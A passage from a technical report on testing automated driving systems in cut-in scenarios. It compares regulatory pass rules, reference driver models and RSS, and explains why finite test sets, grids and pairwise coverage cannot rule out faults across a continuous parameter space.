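| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

At 50 km/h, an automated car must therefore avoid a vehicle that cuts in 30 m ahead, while an automated bus with standing passengers does not have to. If the road user ahead is a pedestrian or cyclist, the bus must meet the same 6 m/s² deceleration requirement as the car.

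The formula uses the gap when the other car is 30 cm into the lane, while the scenario table gives the gap when the lane change begins. In the concrete instance, the car reaches 30 cm after 1.4 seconds. If the ego vehicle has not braked by then, the gap has shrunk from 25 m to 13 m and the TTC is 1.6 s, well above the threshold of 0.94 s, so a collision would count as a failure.

The TTC is measured partway through the encounter, so the ADS's own reaction affects whether it has a duty to avoid a collision. In the same lane change, with a closing speed of 50 km/h and an initial gap of 35 m, an ADS that ignores the drifting car has a TTC of 1.10 s. This is below the threshold of 1.41 s, so it isn't required to avoid a collision. An ADS that starts braking at 3 m/s² after 0.6 seconds has a TTC of 1.43 s, and its lower closing speed reduces the threshold to 1.20 s, so it must avoid the collision.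 The Commission separately requires anticipatory behaviour but sets no numerical criterion for it. A tester can remove the advantage of not braking by calculating the TTC as if the ego vehicle had held its speed.

The formula also assumes that the other car holds its speed, but in the six-parameter cut-in it does not. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h when a car at 80 km/h cuts in 19.5 m ahead and, one second later, brakes at 6 m/s² to a standstill. The ego vehicle has 83 m in which to stop but needs about 93 m, even with the full grip of a dry road. Read literally, the Commission's rule still requires the ego vehicle to avoid the collision. United Nations Regulation 157 has a similar rule but applies it only if the other car maintains its speed. The tester needs a different rule for instances in which the other car brakes after cutting in.

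### Visibility and road surface

The Commission's cut-in rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Regulation 157 uses the same figure but requires the sideways movement to have been visible for that long. A car 1.8 m wide that crosses a 3.5 m lane at an average of 2 m/s is 30 cm into the next lane after 0.71 seconds. This is just too quick for Regulation 157's rule to apply, but the Commission's rule still applies if the car itself was visible for long enough.

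Regulation 157 is also slightly more lenient because it allows 0.35 s where the Commission's formula allows ρ + τ/2 = 0.25 s. This raises the threshold at 50 km/h to 1.51 s, or 20.9 m.

The Commission requires vehicles to meet the cut-in thresholds "independently of environmental conditions". Braking at 6 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. On a road with a coefficient of 0.4, an ego vehicle that starts braking at the 50 km/h threshold hits the other car at about 29 km/h. The Commission probably chose the wording deliberately, since the same text limits its turning and crossing rules to dry roads in proper condition.

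The motorway ODD described earlier allows wet roads and gives no figure for friction, so it may include surfaces on which the vehicle cannot comply by braking as the formula assumes. The manufacturer could exclude roads with a coefficient below 0.61, although the ADS would then have to detect them. It could also have the ADS brake as soon as a car starts to drift into its lane, or travel at nearly the speed of traffic in the next lane when the road is wet.

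### Following, pedestrians and parking

The Commission's rule for following has no threshold and covers even the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead. This is fair when no other vehicle has cut in, because the ADS chooses its own following distance. At 108 km/h, a car ahead that brakes at 7.8 m/s² stops in 58 m. An ego vehicle with the braking and delays assumed in the cut-in formula needs 82.5 m, so it has to stay at least 25 m behind, a time gap of 0.8 seconds. Regulation 157 also sets minimum time gaps for cars at speeds up to 60 km/h, rising from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Above that speed, national rules apply.

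The Commission's rule for unobstructed pedestrians applies at speeds up to 60 km/h for the ego vehicle and 5 km/h for the pedestrian. It also covers cyclists who cross at up to 15 km/h. The pedestrian in the open-view scenario walks at 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h), so the rule would not cover a collision with that pedestrian, even though braking at 3.1 m/s² is enough to prevent it. A manufacturer that wants a meaningful test should set a stricter pass rule than the legal one.

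If something blocked the view, the ADS only has to slow the vehicle by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the scenario with the parked van, the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 km/h and has 12.7 m left when the pedestrian comes into view. Slowing to 16 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 6.7 m, so the ADS fails if it takes more than 0.6 seconds to react and for the brakes to take effect.

The fixed reduction can favour a vehicle that hits the pedestrian at a higher speed. If the reduction is measured from the speed when the pedestrian appears, a vehicle that passes the van at 60 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 40 km/h meets the requirement, while one that passes at 30 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h does not. Measuring from the speed before the vehicle reached the van would count any slowing down in advance, but the text does not specify the starting point. A limit on impact speed would avoid the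 problem.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these figures unchanged but added a stricter rule for automated valet parking, in which the vehicle drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are in its path in the direction of travel. This is close to the absolute rule that would be unworkable on a motorway, but parking systems can come much closer to meeting it by driving slowly. With the braking and delays in the cut-in formula, a vehicle needs 7.9 m to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.3 m from 10 km/h.

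### The competent and careful driver in Regulation 157

Formulas like the Commission's describe what a braking system can do. Another approach is to ask what a good driver would have done. The guidance in Regulation 157 includes two simulated drivers for deciding which collisions are preventable, and therefore which ones the ADS must avoid.

In a cut-in, the first of these, usually called the competent and careful driver model, works as follows:

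1. It ignores the other car until the car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its own lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes if the TTC is below two seconds, and reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds.

In the concrete instance, the other car leaves the wandering zone after 0.8 seconds and the model starts to brake after 2.0 seconds. By then the gap is 8.7 m. The model matches the other car's speed with 1.7 m to spare, so the collision counts as preventable.

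The delays don't depend on how fast the other car moves over. The model begins to brake 0.7 seconds before the other car enters the ego vehicle's path if that car crosses the lane at 0.5 m/s, but 0.7 seconds after it enters if it crosses at 2 m/s.

The model can also contradict the cut-in formula in the same regulation. Suppose the closing speed is 50 km/h, the other car starts its lane change 42 m ahead at a sideways speed of 1 m/s, and both cars hold their speeds until the ego vehicle reacts. When the other car is 30 cm into the lane, the TTC is 1.61 s, so the formula requires the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. The simulated driver starts to brake with 14.8 m left but needs 16.8 m, so the collision counts as unpreventable under the model. The formula is a requirement and the model is guidance, so a tester should not use the model to excuse this collision.

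### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The second simulated driver in Regulation 157 is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. It first checks whether the two vehicles' paths are likely to cross. They are if the other car, at its current sideways speed, would reach the ego vehicle before the ego vehicle had passed it completely, with an allowance of 0.1 seconds.

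The model then calculates two risk values between 0 and 1. The proactive value P covers the possibility that the other car brakes to a standstill. It compares the gap with two distances,

d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7),

where v is the ego vehicle's speed and w the other car's, both in m/s. The model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle, and braking of 7 m/s² for the other car. P is roughly 0 when the gap is longer than d_safe and 1 when it is shorter than d_unsafe, and changes evenly between them. It is called fuzzy because a situation can be partly unsafe.

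The critical value C works the same way but assumes that the other car holds its speed, so it rises only when a collision is already close. If C is zero, the model brakes at 4P m/s². Otherwise it brakes at 4 + 2C m/s², up to the maximum of 6.

In the concrete instance, d_safe is 106 m and d_unsafe is 65 m, so a gap of 25 m gives P = 1. The critical value is still zero, because the ego vehicle needs only 15 m to slow down comfortably when the other car's speed is steady. The model detects the lane change after 0.4 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² from 1.1 seconds, and keeps a gap of almost 6 m. It brakes about half as hard as the competent and careful driver model and leaves more than three times the distance.

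Its weakness is that it can overreact to small sideways movements. At these speeds, with the cars 1.7 m apart sideways, a drift of 0.4 m/s towards the ego vehicle is enough to trigger braking, even if the other driver is only wandering within the lane.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is used to judge how the ego vehicle responded. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), the goal of RSS is to guarantee that a vehicle will not cause an accident, but not that it will never be involved in one.

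RSS first defines a safe distance between a rear car travelling at v and a front car travelling at w. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can (b_max) while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ, and then brakes at only b_min. The rear car must still stop in time, so the safe distance is

d_min = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − w²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

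RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. If the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, the situation is dangerous and they must make a "proper response". For the rear car, this means braking at b_min or harder after the response time. If they collide, the vehicle that did not respond properly is responsible.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on, where both share responsibility for avoiding a collision. The guarantee depends on the assumed limits, so it no longer holds if the front car can brake harder than b_max or a wet road prevents the rear car from braking as hard as b_min.

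The choice of limits matters just as much for testing. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 7.8 m/s², the safe distance in the concrete instance is 67 m. The other car created the danger by moving in 25 m ahead of the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle would not be responsible for a collision if it braked at 6 m/s² in time. The earlier run with braking at 3 m/s² and a margin of 4.9 m would fail, although the cars did not collide. Lowering b_min to 3 m/s² would make gentle braking acceptable but raise the safe distance to 150 m, far more than drivers keep on a busy motorway.

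RSS is therefore useful alongside a collision rule but works poorly in place of one. An RSS check can identify a vehicle that avoided a collision by luck, but it can also pass a vehicle that braked exactly as required and hit a car it could have avoided by braking harder.

### How many collisions each rule excuses

Alms and colleagues ran the two simulated drivers, RSS and Regulation 157's cut-in formula on the same kinds of cut-in, with each controlling the ego vehicle. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe the formula as a driver that brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.35 seconds after the TTC falls below a threshold. The other car started up to 60 m ahead and moved sideways at 0.1–3 m/s. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

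| Driver | Speeds up to 60 km/h | Speeds of 70–130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver model | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| Regulation 157 cut-in formula | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| RSS | 5.3 | 10.4 |

If the pass rule is based on one of these driver models, an ADS is allowed to collide only in the scenarios where the model also collides. At the lower speeds, a rule based on the competent and careful driver model would allow more than four times as many collisions as one based on the Fuzzy Safety Model. The percentages describe the simulated combinations and not real traffic, where very short gaps and very fast lane changes are rare.

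Much of the difference comes from anticipation. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, points out that the other three models either do nothing or brake fully, while defensive drivers slow down comfortably before an emergency. The Fuzzy Safety Model did best when the paper compared the models' classifications with real traffic data, which led to its inclusion in the proposal to amend Regulation 157.

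### A test on 38 near-crashes

Those traffic data came from everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both simulated drivers on real near-crashes instead. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual journeys in six regions of the United States. In each cut-in, the driver had braked sharply and avoided a collision.

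With the driver's braking removed from each event, the ego vehicle continued at a constant speed until a model braked. With no reaction from either the driver or a model, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| Compared with the human driver | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no collision | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
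| Did not brake, no collision | 4 | 0 |

When the competent and careful driver model braked, it did so a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human drivers. All three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast, as expected from a model with fixed delays. The human drivers braked before the other car had left its lane in 63 per cent of events, compared with 35 per cent for the model.

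The Fuzzy Safety Model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans, and more than two seconds earlier in five events. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

Three collisions out of 24 would by themselves be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 32 per cent. The sample includes only drivers who avoided a crash, but this probably biases the comparison against a model only slightly, because only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. A bigger limitation is that the sample leaves out drivers who steered, so it provides no evidence about cut-ins where steering was the better choice.

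In the preprint of the study, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) say they believe the sample represents average or somewhat less safe drivers. In the sample, 66 per cent of drivers were under 35, compared with 32 per cent of licensed drivers in the United States. The recordings were also selected mainly by hard braking or swerving, so drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed down gently would mostly be missing. A model of a competent and careful driver should have done better than the drivers in the sample, but this one did worse.

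The competent and careful driver model labels as unpreventable some collisions that ordinary drivers avoided, so an ADS could pass its tests and still crash where a human would not. Olleja and colleagues warn that the Fuzzy Safety Model may make the opposite error, so that an ADS fails for a collision no human could have prevented. For example, the model could brake when another vehicle drifts slightly, which a good driver would ignore, and so avoid a collision that the driver could not when that vehicle suddenly changes lanes seconds later.

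For a collision rule, the second error is more acceptable. Under Regulation 157, an ADS is expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The researchers also worry that a system that reacts like the Fuzzy Safety Model would annoy its users and surprise other road users. But the pass rule uses the model only to decide which collisions count as failures, so the ADS does not have to copy its braking. Engineers can check for needless braking with a separate rule.

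### Drivers who can steer

Both simulated drivers can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) gave one of the reference models an evasive lane change and found that the benchmark became more demanding, especially at large speed differences. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Braking at 6 m/s² takes a distance of Δv²/12 to remove a speed difference of Δv. Moving 2 m sideways at 4 m/s² takes one second, and the gap shrinks by Δv × 1 s in that time. Above a speed difference of 12 m/s (43 km/h), steering therefore needs less room than braking, provided that the next lane is free and the tyres have enough grip.

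A driver who steers can therefore prevent some collisions that a driver who only brakes cannot. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" implies that some risk will remain. The amount depends on what the simulated driver can do.

The global rules for ADSs adopted in June 2026 still use a human driver as the benchmark. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft required an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. To apply that standard to a cut-in, a manufacturer needs a model of that driver, and should record which model it used and why.

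## Why no finite test set covers a logical scenario

The gap in the cut-in can take any value from 5 to 80 m, but each test uses only one. A test is a single point in the six-dimensional parameter space, so even a million tests fill none of its volume. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither road tests nor simulations can exhaustively cover even a small ODD.

Finitely many tests cover zero volume of a logical scenario's continuous parameter space, but they can still be useful. An engineer who has driven a 40-tonne lorry across a bridge does not need to repeat the test with 39 tonnes, because the engineer knows how bridges respond to weight. Someone testing an ADS needs similar knowledge about the system to draw conclusions about parameter values they have not tested.

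### A system that passes every test and fails between them

Suppose a tester runs the cut-in 76 times, once at each whole-metre distance from 5 to 80 m, with the other five values fixed. The ADS decides whether to react from a single camera image taken when the lane change begins, and its detector misses any car between 31.2 and 31.6 m away. The ADS brakes at 31 m and 32 m and passes all 76 tests, but at 31.4 m it does not brake, and the vehicle hits the other car.

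Testing every 0.2 m would reveal this fault but not one confined to gaps between 31.25 and 31.35 m. Any finite set of tests leaves some small region untested. A system that fails only in that region would produce the same test results as a safe system, so no analysis of the results could tell the two apart. Choosing the tests at random does not change this, although it allows statements about the probability of failure.

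The example depends on the ADS using a single camera image. If the ADS checked 20 images a second, the other car would still pass through the blind band in most runs that began with a larger gap. But at a closing speed of 30 km/h it would cross the band in 0.05 seconds, and missing one image of a car that the ADS was already tracking would rarely matter. A fault this narrow is dangerous mainly when the software decides once and does not check again.

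Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that replacing a continuous range with selected values leaves gaps that can hide safety violations. A system with a hidden fault is therefore possible, although this does not show that anyone has built one. To rule out such a fault, the tester needs a reason to believe that similar encounters have similar outcomes.

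### What a Lipschitz bound buys

One way to state that belief precisely is to limit how fast the safety margin can change. Scale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and let h(x) be the safety margin of a run with parameter values x. A Lipschitz bound says that

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the largest difference between x and y in any one parameter, and L is a constant. If the run at x passes with margin m, the margin at y is at least m − L × d(x, y). This is positive whenever d(x, y) is less than m/L. One passed test therefore vouches for a whole cell around it, with a half-width of m/L in every direction. With n parameters, filling the space takes about

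(L/2m)ⁿ

cells, and each needs a run. For L = 10 and m = 0.5, the half-width is 0.05, so each cell spans a tenth of every range. The table assumes runs of 30 seconds on 1,000 simulators working in real time.

| Parameters | Runs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 8 hours |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 35 days |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 9.5 years |

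Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, give the same count of cells for automated driving. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, present the corresponding guarantee for control systems in general. If even the worst result on the grid satisfies the property by at least L times the largest distance to an untested point, the property is certain to hold everywhere. Samari and colleagues warn that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes the approach suitable mainly for simulators.

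An engineer can easily underestimate L by varying one parameter at a time. If the measured slope is 10 for each of the six parameters, L must be 60 to allow for all six changing together. Cubic cells would then require 60⁶ runs, or about 47 billion.

The cut-in gives a more realistic value of L. The earlier run of the concrete instance with braking at 3 m/s² had a safety margin of 4.9 m. Shortening the gap by a metre reduces the margin by a metre, so the slope is 75 m over the full range of gaps. The slope is 72 m for the speed difference, 9 m for the sideways speed, 2 m for the other car's braking and 0.4 m for the lane width. The ego vehicle's speed makes no difference here. These slopes add up to L ≈ 158 m. If that value held everywhere and every test passed with a margin of 4.9 m, the tester would need 17 cells per parameter, or 24 million runs. With margins of 1 m, the tester would need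 about 260 billion runs.

Making the cells wider in some directions than others greatly reduces the number of runs. One value each for the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's braking and the lane width would be enough, combined with 30 gaps, 29 speed differences and 4 sideways speeds, for a total of 3,480 runs. But the slopes do not hold everywhere. If the other car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle's speed and the other car's exact braking rate both matter a great deal.

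The bound is weaker when a simulator is checked against track tests. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), which is about programs that predict how an environment will respond, considers a program that matches reality to within ε at every tested point. If every point is within ρ of a tested one, the program's error is at most ε + 2Lρ. The factor of 2 appears because both the program and reality can change between tests. With L = 10 and ρ = 0.05, a simulator that matched the track exactly in every test could be wrong by as much as 1 between tests, which is twice the margin of 0.5.

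### Where the bound fails

Testing can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. In the 76 tests of the faulty detector, neighbouring results would differ by about a metre, with no sign of the sudden drop between 31 and 32 m. The tester therefore has to justify L from knowledge of how the system works.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) defends the assumption on physical grounds. Its measure of danger is based on the distance between vehicles, which changes continuously as they move, and many other physical relationships are also continuous. This is a good argument for the distance at a given moment, but the safety margin of a whole run also depends on the ADS's decisions, which can change discontinuously.

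Suppose an ADS responds to a cut-in by braking when the gap is below 25 m and by moving into the right lane when it is larger. Gaps of 24.9 m and 25.1 m then lead to different manoeuvres with unrelated safety margins, so no finite L applies across the switch. Testers can treat each manoeuvre as a separate scenario with its own bound, but only if they know where the switch occurs.

Detection thresholds cause similar jumps. A detector may report a car only when its confidence reaches 0.5. If the confidence stays at 0.49 for another second at a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by 8 m more before the ADS reacts.

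Learned perception makes abrupt changes in a vehicle's behavior hard to predict. Neurohr and colleagues note that scenario-based testing often assumes that small changes to a scenario cause only small changes in the outcome, although a small change to an image can make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. They therefore want testers to provide evidence for this assumption wherever they use it.

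The problem may be more serious for some tasks than for others. *When and How Severely* (2026) disturbed the input of driving models that combine vision, language and control. In lane keeping and following, the models deteriorated early, but mostly through small, continuous deviations. When the disturbance changed a model's decision, the result fell into the two most severe categories in 2.9 per cent of cases for lane keeping, 8.8 per cent at intersections and 11.8 per cent at stop signals. A Lipschitz bound is therefore easier to defend for following a car than for deciding whether to stop.

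Even for a perfectly smooth system, the cells that the bound covers shrink to zero size at the edge of the failure region, because the margin falls to zero there. Suppose the ego vehicle collides at gaps below 20 m, and each metre above that adds a metre of margin. If the tester cautiously assumes a slope of two, a test at 25 m has a margin of 5 m and covers gaps down to 22.5 m. The next test, at 22.5 m, covers gaps down to 21.25 m. Each further test halves the uncovered strip above 20 m, so no finite number of tests covers all of it.

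Ten tests narrow the strip to 5 mm when there is only one parameter, which is good enough. With six parameters, the edge is a five-dimensional surface, and halving the width of the strip takes about 32 times as many cells along that surface. The six-parameter cut-in always has such an edge because it includes collisions that no braking can prevent.

### Computers store finitely many values

A simulator can represent only finitely many gaps between 5 and 80 m, so its parameter space is finite and a tester could, in principle, run all of it. But in the usual 64-bit format, the gap alone has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible values. At a million runs a second, trying each one once with the other five parameters fixed would take about 570 years.

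Rounding the values reduces the number of combinations but still leaves far too many to test. With steps of 0.1 km/h for both speeds, 0.1 m for the gap, 0.01 m/s for the sideways speed, 0.01 m for the lane width and 0.1 m/s² for the braking, there are about 76 trillion combinations before the constraint removes a few per cent. Rounding also brings back the original assumption, because a tester who runs a gap of 31.4 m and skips 31.43 m, which can also occur on the road, is relying on the two having the same outcome.

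Exhaustive testing is possible when the parameters are few and discrete, such as the number of lanes and whether there is a slip road. Even then, one run per combination is enough only if repeating it would give the same result.

### Testing only the worst corner

A tester needs far fewer runs if increasing each parameter either always raises the danger or always lowers it. Samari and colleagues note that this property, called monotonicity, can reduce or remove the need for a Lipschitz bound in some systems. With monotonicity, a pass at a gap of 25 m and a speed difference of 30 km/h would also cover every combination of a larger gap and a smaller speed difference, which is 37 per cent of the rectangle formed by those two ranges. A pass at the worst corner of the parameter space would cover the whole space, however many parameters there were.

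*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes test methods that rank scenarios by how critical they are. These methods make a scenario more critical by bringing obstacles closer or speeding up the vehicle that might cause a conflict.

In the six-parameter cut-in, the obvious worst corner has a gap of 5 m, a speed difference of 60 km/h and a sideways speed of 2 m/s. Braking cannot prevent that collision, so a reasonable pass rule does not count it as a failure, and the tester learns nothing about the ADS from the run. The tester would instead have to check the hardest cut-ins in which a vehicle can still avoid a collision, and these form a surface with infinitely many points.

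Limiting the sideways speed to 1 m/s exposes a different problem. Suppose the speed difference is still 60 km/h, the other car holds its speed, and the ADS brakes at 6 m/s² after one second. The cars are each 5 m long and are 1.7 m apart sideways.

| Gap when the lane change begins | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 to about 17 m | The ego vehicle gets past before the other car reaches its path |
| About 17 to 40 m | Collision |
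| More than about 40 m | The ego vehicle brakes in time |

Tests at 5 m and 80 m both pass, yet the vehicle collides across almost a third of the range. The ADS's own decisions can produce a similar pattern. In the CARLA lane-change tests described earlier, testing only the highest speed would have missed the autopilot's collisions at lower speeds.

Hauer and Holzmüller make the worst-case argument more carefully. They use an optimisation program to search for the scenario in which the system performs worst, and if the system stays within its safe limits there, they assume it does so throughout the logical scenario. They stress that the worst case depends on the system, so a scenario that exposes a fault in one version may be useless for testing a slightly different one. But the search also consists of finitely many runs, so it can miss a band as narrow as the detector's. Hauer and Holzmüller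 acknowledge that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults.

### Parameters left out of the description

The outcome of a cut-in can also depend on factors outside its six parameters, such as the colour of the other car, the position of the sun and the ego vehicle's load. The arguments so far have ignored these factors. Each concrete scenario is therefore a set of different runs that share the same six values. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a search over the parameters cannot reveal dangers caused by factors that the scenario description or the simulator leaves out.

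The safety margin also depends on timing inside the ADS, which is easy to overlook. If the software processes sensor data every 0.1 seconds, the lane change can begin just before or just after an update. In the concrete instance, reacting 0.1 seconds later reduces the margin from 4.9 to 3.8 m. If the margin were only half a metre, the same delay could cause a collision.

Leaving out an important parameter can also distort the results systematically. When de Gelder and Op den Camp dropped the sideways speed and assumed that the other car changed lanes instantly, many previously uncritical encounters became critical because the ego vehicle had less time to react. Including the other car's initial acceleration made the simplified scenarios match the originals better. But each extra parameter multiplies the number of cells, by ten in the example with L = 10 and m = 0.5. No list of parameters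 is complete, so the tester has to stop adding them at some point and accept that the remaining influences will vary or stay at whatever value the simulator uses.

The simulator is one of those influences. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), one lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators. It reached its destination in all three but failed the test in two.

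### Different results from identical runs

Results can vary even when the tester repeats a run in the same simulator with the same settings. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that road users in repeated CARLA runs were up to 59 cm away from their average path. The variation stayed within the 1 cm the team considered acceptable only when the computer used no more than 75 per cent of its capacity and the run stopped at the first collision. Rounding errors alone do not explain this, because a computer that performs the same operations in the same order makes the same errors each time. But the order can change when several processors share the work.

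Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each. In 96 of them (43.6 per cent), the number of safety violations differed between runs. That count includes scenarios with one collision in some runs and two in others, so the proportion that switched between pass and fail may be lower. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, although the driving software and the scenarios also differed.

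A motorway cut-in, one of the most variable CARLA scenarios, produced six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the journey. In another, the other car was still behind when it moved over, and the ego vehicle recovered from a gentler impact. A tester who ran the scenario once would have recorded only one of the six outcomes.

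Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also found that inconsistent results were common in five test set-ups using two simulators. Shorter tests may reduce this inconsistency. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cut failed tests of a lift system and a mobile robot down to the parts needed to cause the failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added irrelevant variation.

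Weng and colleagues note that visiting each point once is not enough when runs vary. A scenario that fails in one run out of ten, on average, has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten times in a row. Variation also shrinks the region that the Lipschitz bound covers around each test. If repeated runs at the same values can differ in margin by as much as s, a pass with margin m guarantees passes only within a half-width of (m − s)/L. With L = 10, m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, the six-parameter cut-in needs 64 million cells instead of one million.

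## Choosing which concrete scenarios to run

A tester with 1,000 simulators can run the cut-in millions of times, but may get only a few dozen runs on a test track. In both cases, the tester has to guess where the failures are before choosing the runs, and each method of choosing is based on a different guess.

### Boundary values and grids

Software testers often divide a program's inputs into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike. They test one value from each class and the values at its edges, where a programmer may have written "less than" instead of "at most". *DSpec2Test* (2026) presents a tool that does this for ordinary software. In each class, its first test leaves every variable free, and each further test fixes one variable at an edge and leaves the others free.

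For the cut-in, this gives one free run and two runs for each of the six parameters, or 13 in total. Leaving the other parameters free avoids contradictions, such as an ego vehicle at 60 km/h and another car that is 60 km/h slower and therefore stationary. But a gap of 5 m tests very little if both cars happen to have the same speed and the other car doesn't brake, so the tester should choose demanding values for the other parameters.

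An ADS also does not necessarily fail at the ends of a range. The earlier cut-in, for example, led to a collision only at intermediate gaps. Hauer and Holzmüller therefore treat each logical scenario as an equivalence class and the worst-case scenario their search looks for as its boundary value.

A grid also covers the middle of each range. Five evenly spaced values for each of the six parameters give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The rule that the other car must travel at 20 km/h or more removes three of the 25 combinations of ego speed and speed difference, leaving 13,750 runs. At 30 seconds each, they take 115 hours on one simulator running in real time. A grid is easy to explain to an assessor and can show the rough shape of the failure region. However, the gap values in this grid are almost 19 m apart, and using ten values per parameter would multiply the number of combinations by 64.

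Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) compared a coarse grid with a fine one in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction, where the ego vehicle has to stop or steer around it, and varied the ego vehicle's speed and the time to collision (TTC). A grid of 25 runs showed the same broad regions of outcomes as one of 1,165, but its estimate of the TTC at which the outcome changes was off by up to 0.5 seconds, or 7 m at 50 km/h. In 22 of the 1,165 runs, the vehicle could not avoid the collision but could still reduce its severity. At that rate, a 25-run grid would probably contain no such run.

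Hungar suggests using fewer grid points where accidents are unlikely. This saves runs, but the tester has to know where those places are before testing, and a software fault could show up in one of them.

### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only a few parameters. *WM-Cov* (2026) counts pairs of features as well as single ones because driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. With five values per parameter, covering every pair of values takes at least 25 runs, since the gap and the braking alone have 25 combinations and each run tests only one of them.

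For six parameters, 25 runs are also enough if the tester ignores the constraint. The tester numbers each parameter's values from 0 to 4 and makes one run for every combination of ego speed i and gap j. In that run, the other car's braking gets value number i + j, the speed difference i + 2j, the sideways speed i + 3j and the lane width i + 4j. If a result is above 4, the tester subtracts 5 until it is between 0 and 4. Each of the 375 possible pairs of values then occurs exactly once. The table shows the braking, in m/s², in each of the 25 runs.

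| Ego speed | Gap 5 m | 23.75 m | 42.5 m | 61.25 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 77.5 km/h | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 95 km/h | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 112.5 km/h | 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 130 km/h | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Three of these runs break the 20 km/h rule. The tester can reduce the speed difference in each and add a copy of the original run with a faster ego vehicle, so 28 runs cover every permitted pair.

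The top left corner of the table shows that a set covering every pair of values can still miss a combination of three. Suppose the ADS fails when a car cuts in closely in slow traffic and then brakes hard, with an ego speed of 60 or 77.5 km/h, a gap of 5 or 23.75 m, and braking of 4.5 or 6 m/s². The full grid contains 700 such runs, about 5 per cent of the total, but the set of 28 contains none. It includes slow traffic with short gaps, slow traffic with hard braking, and short gaps with hard braking, but never all three together. Covering every triple of values would expose this failure, but it takes at least 125 runs.

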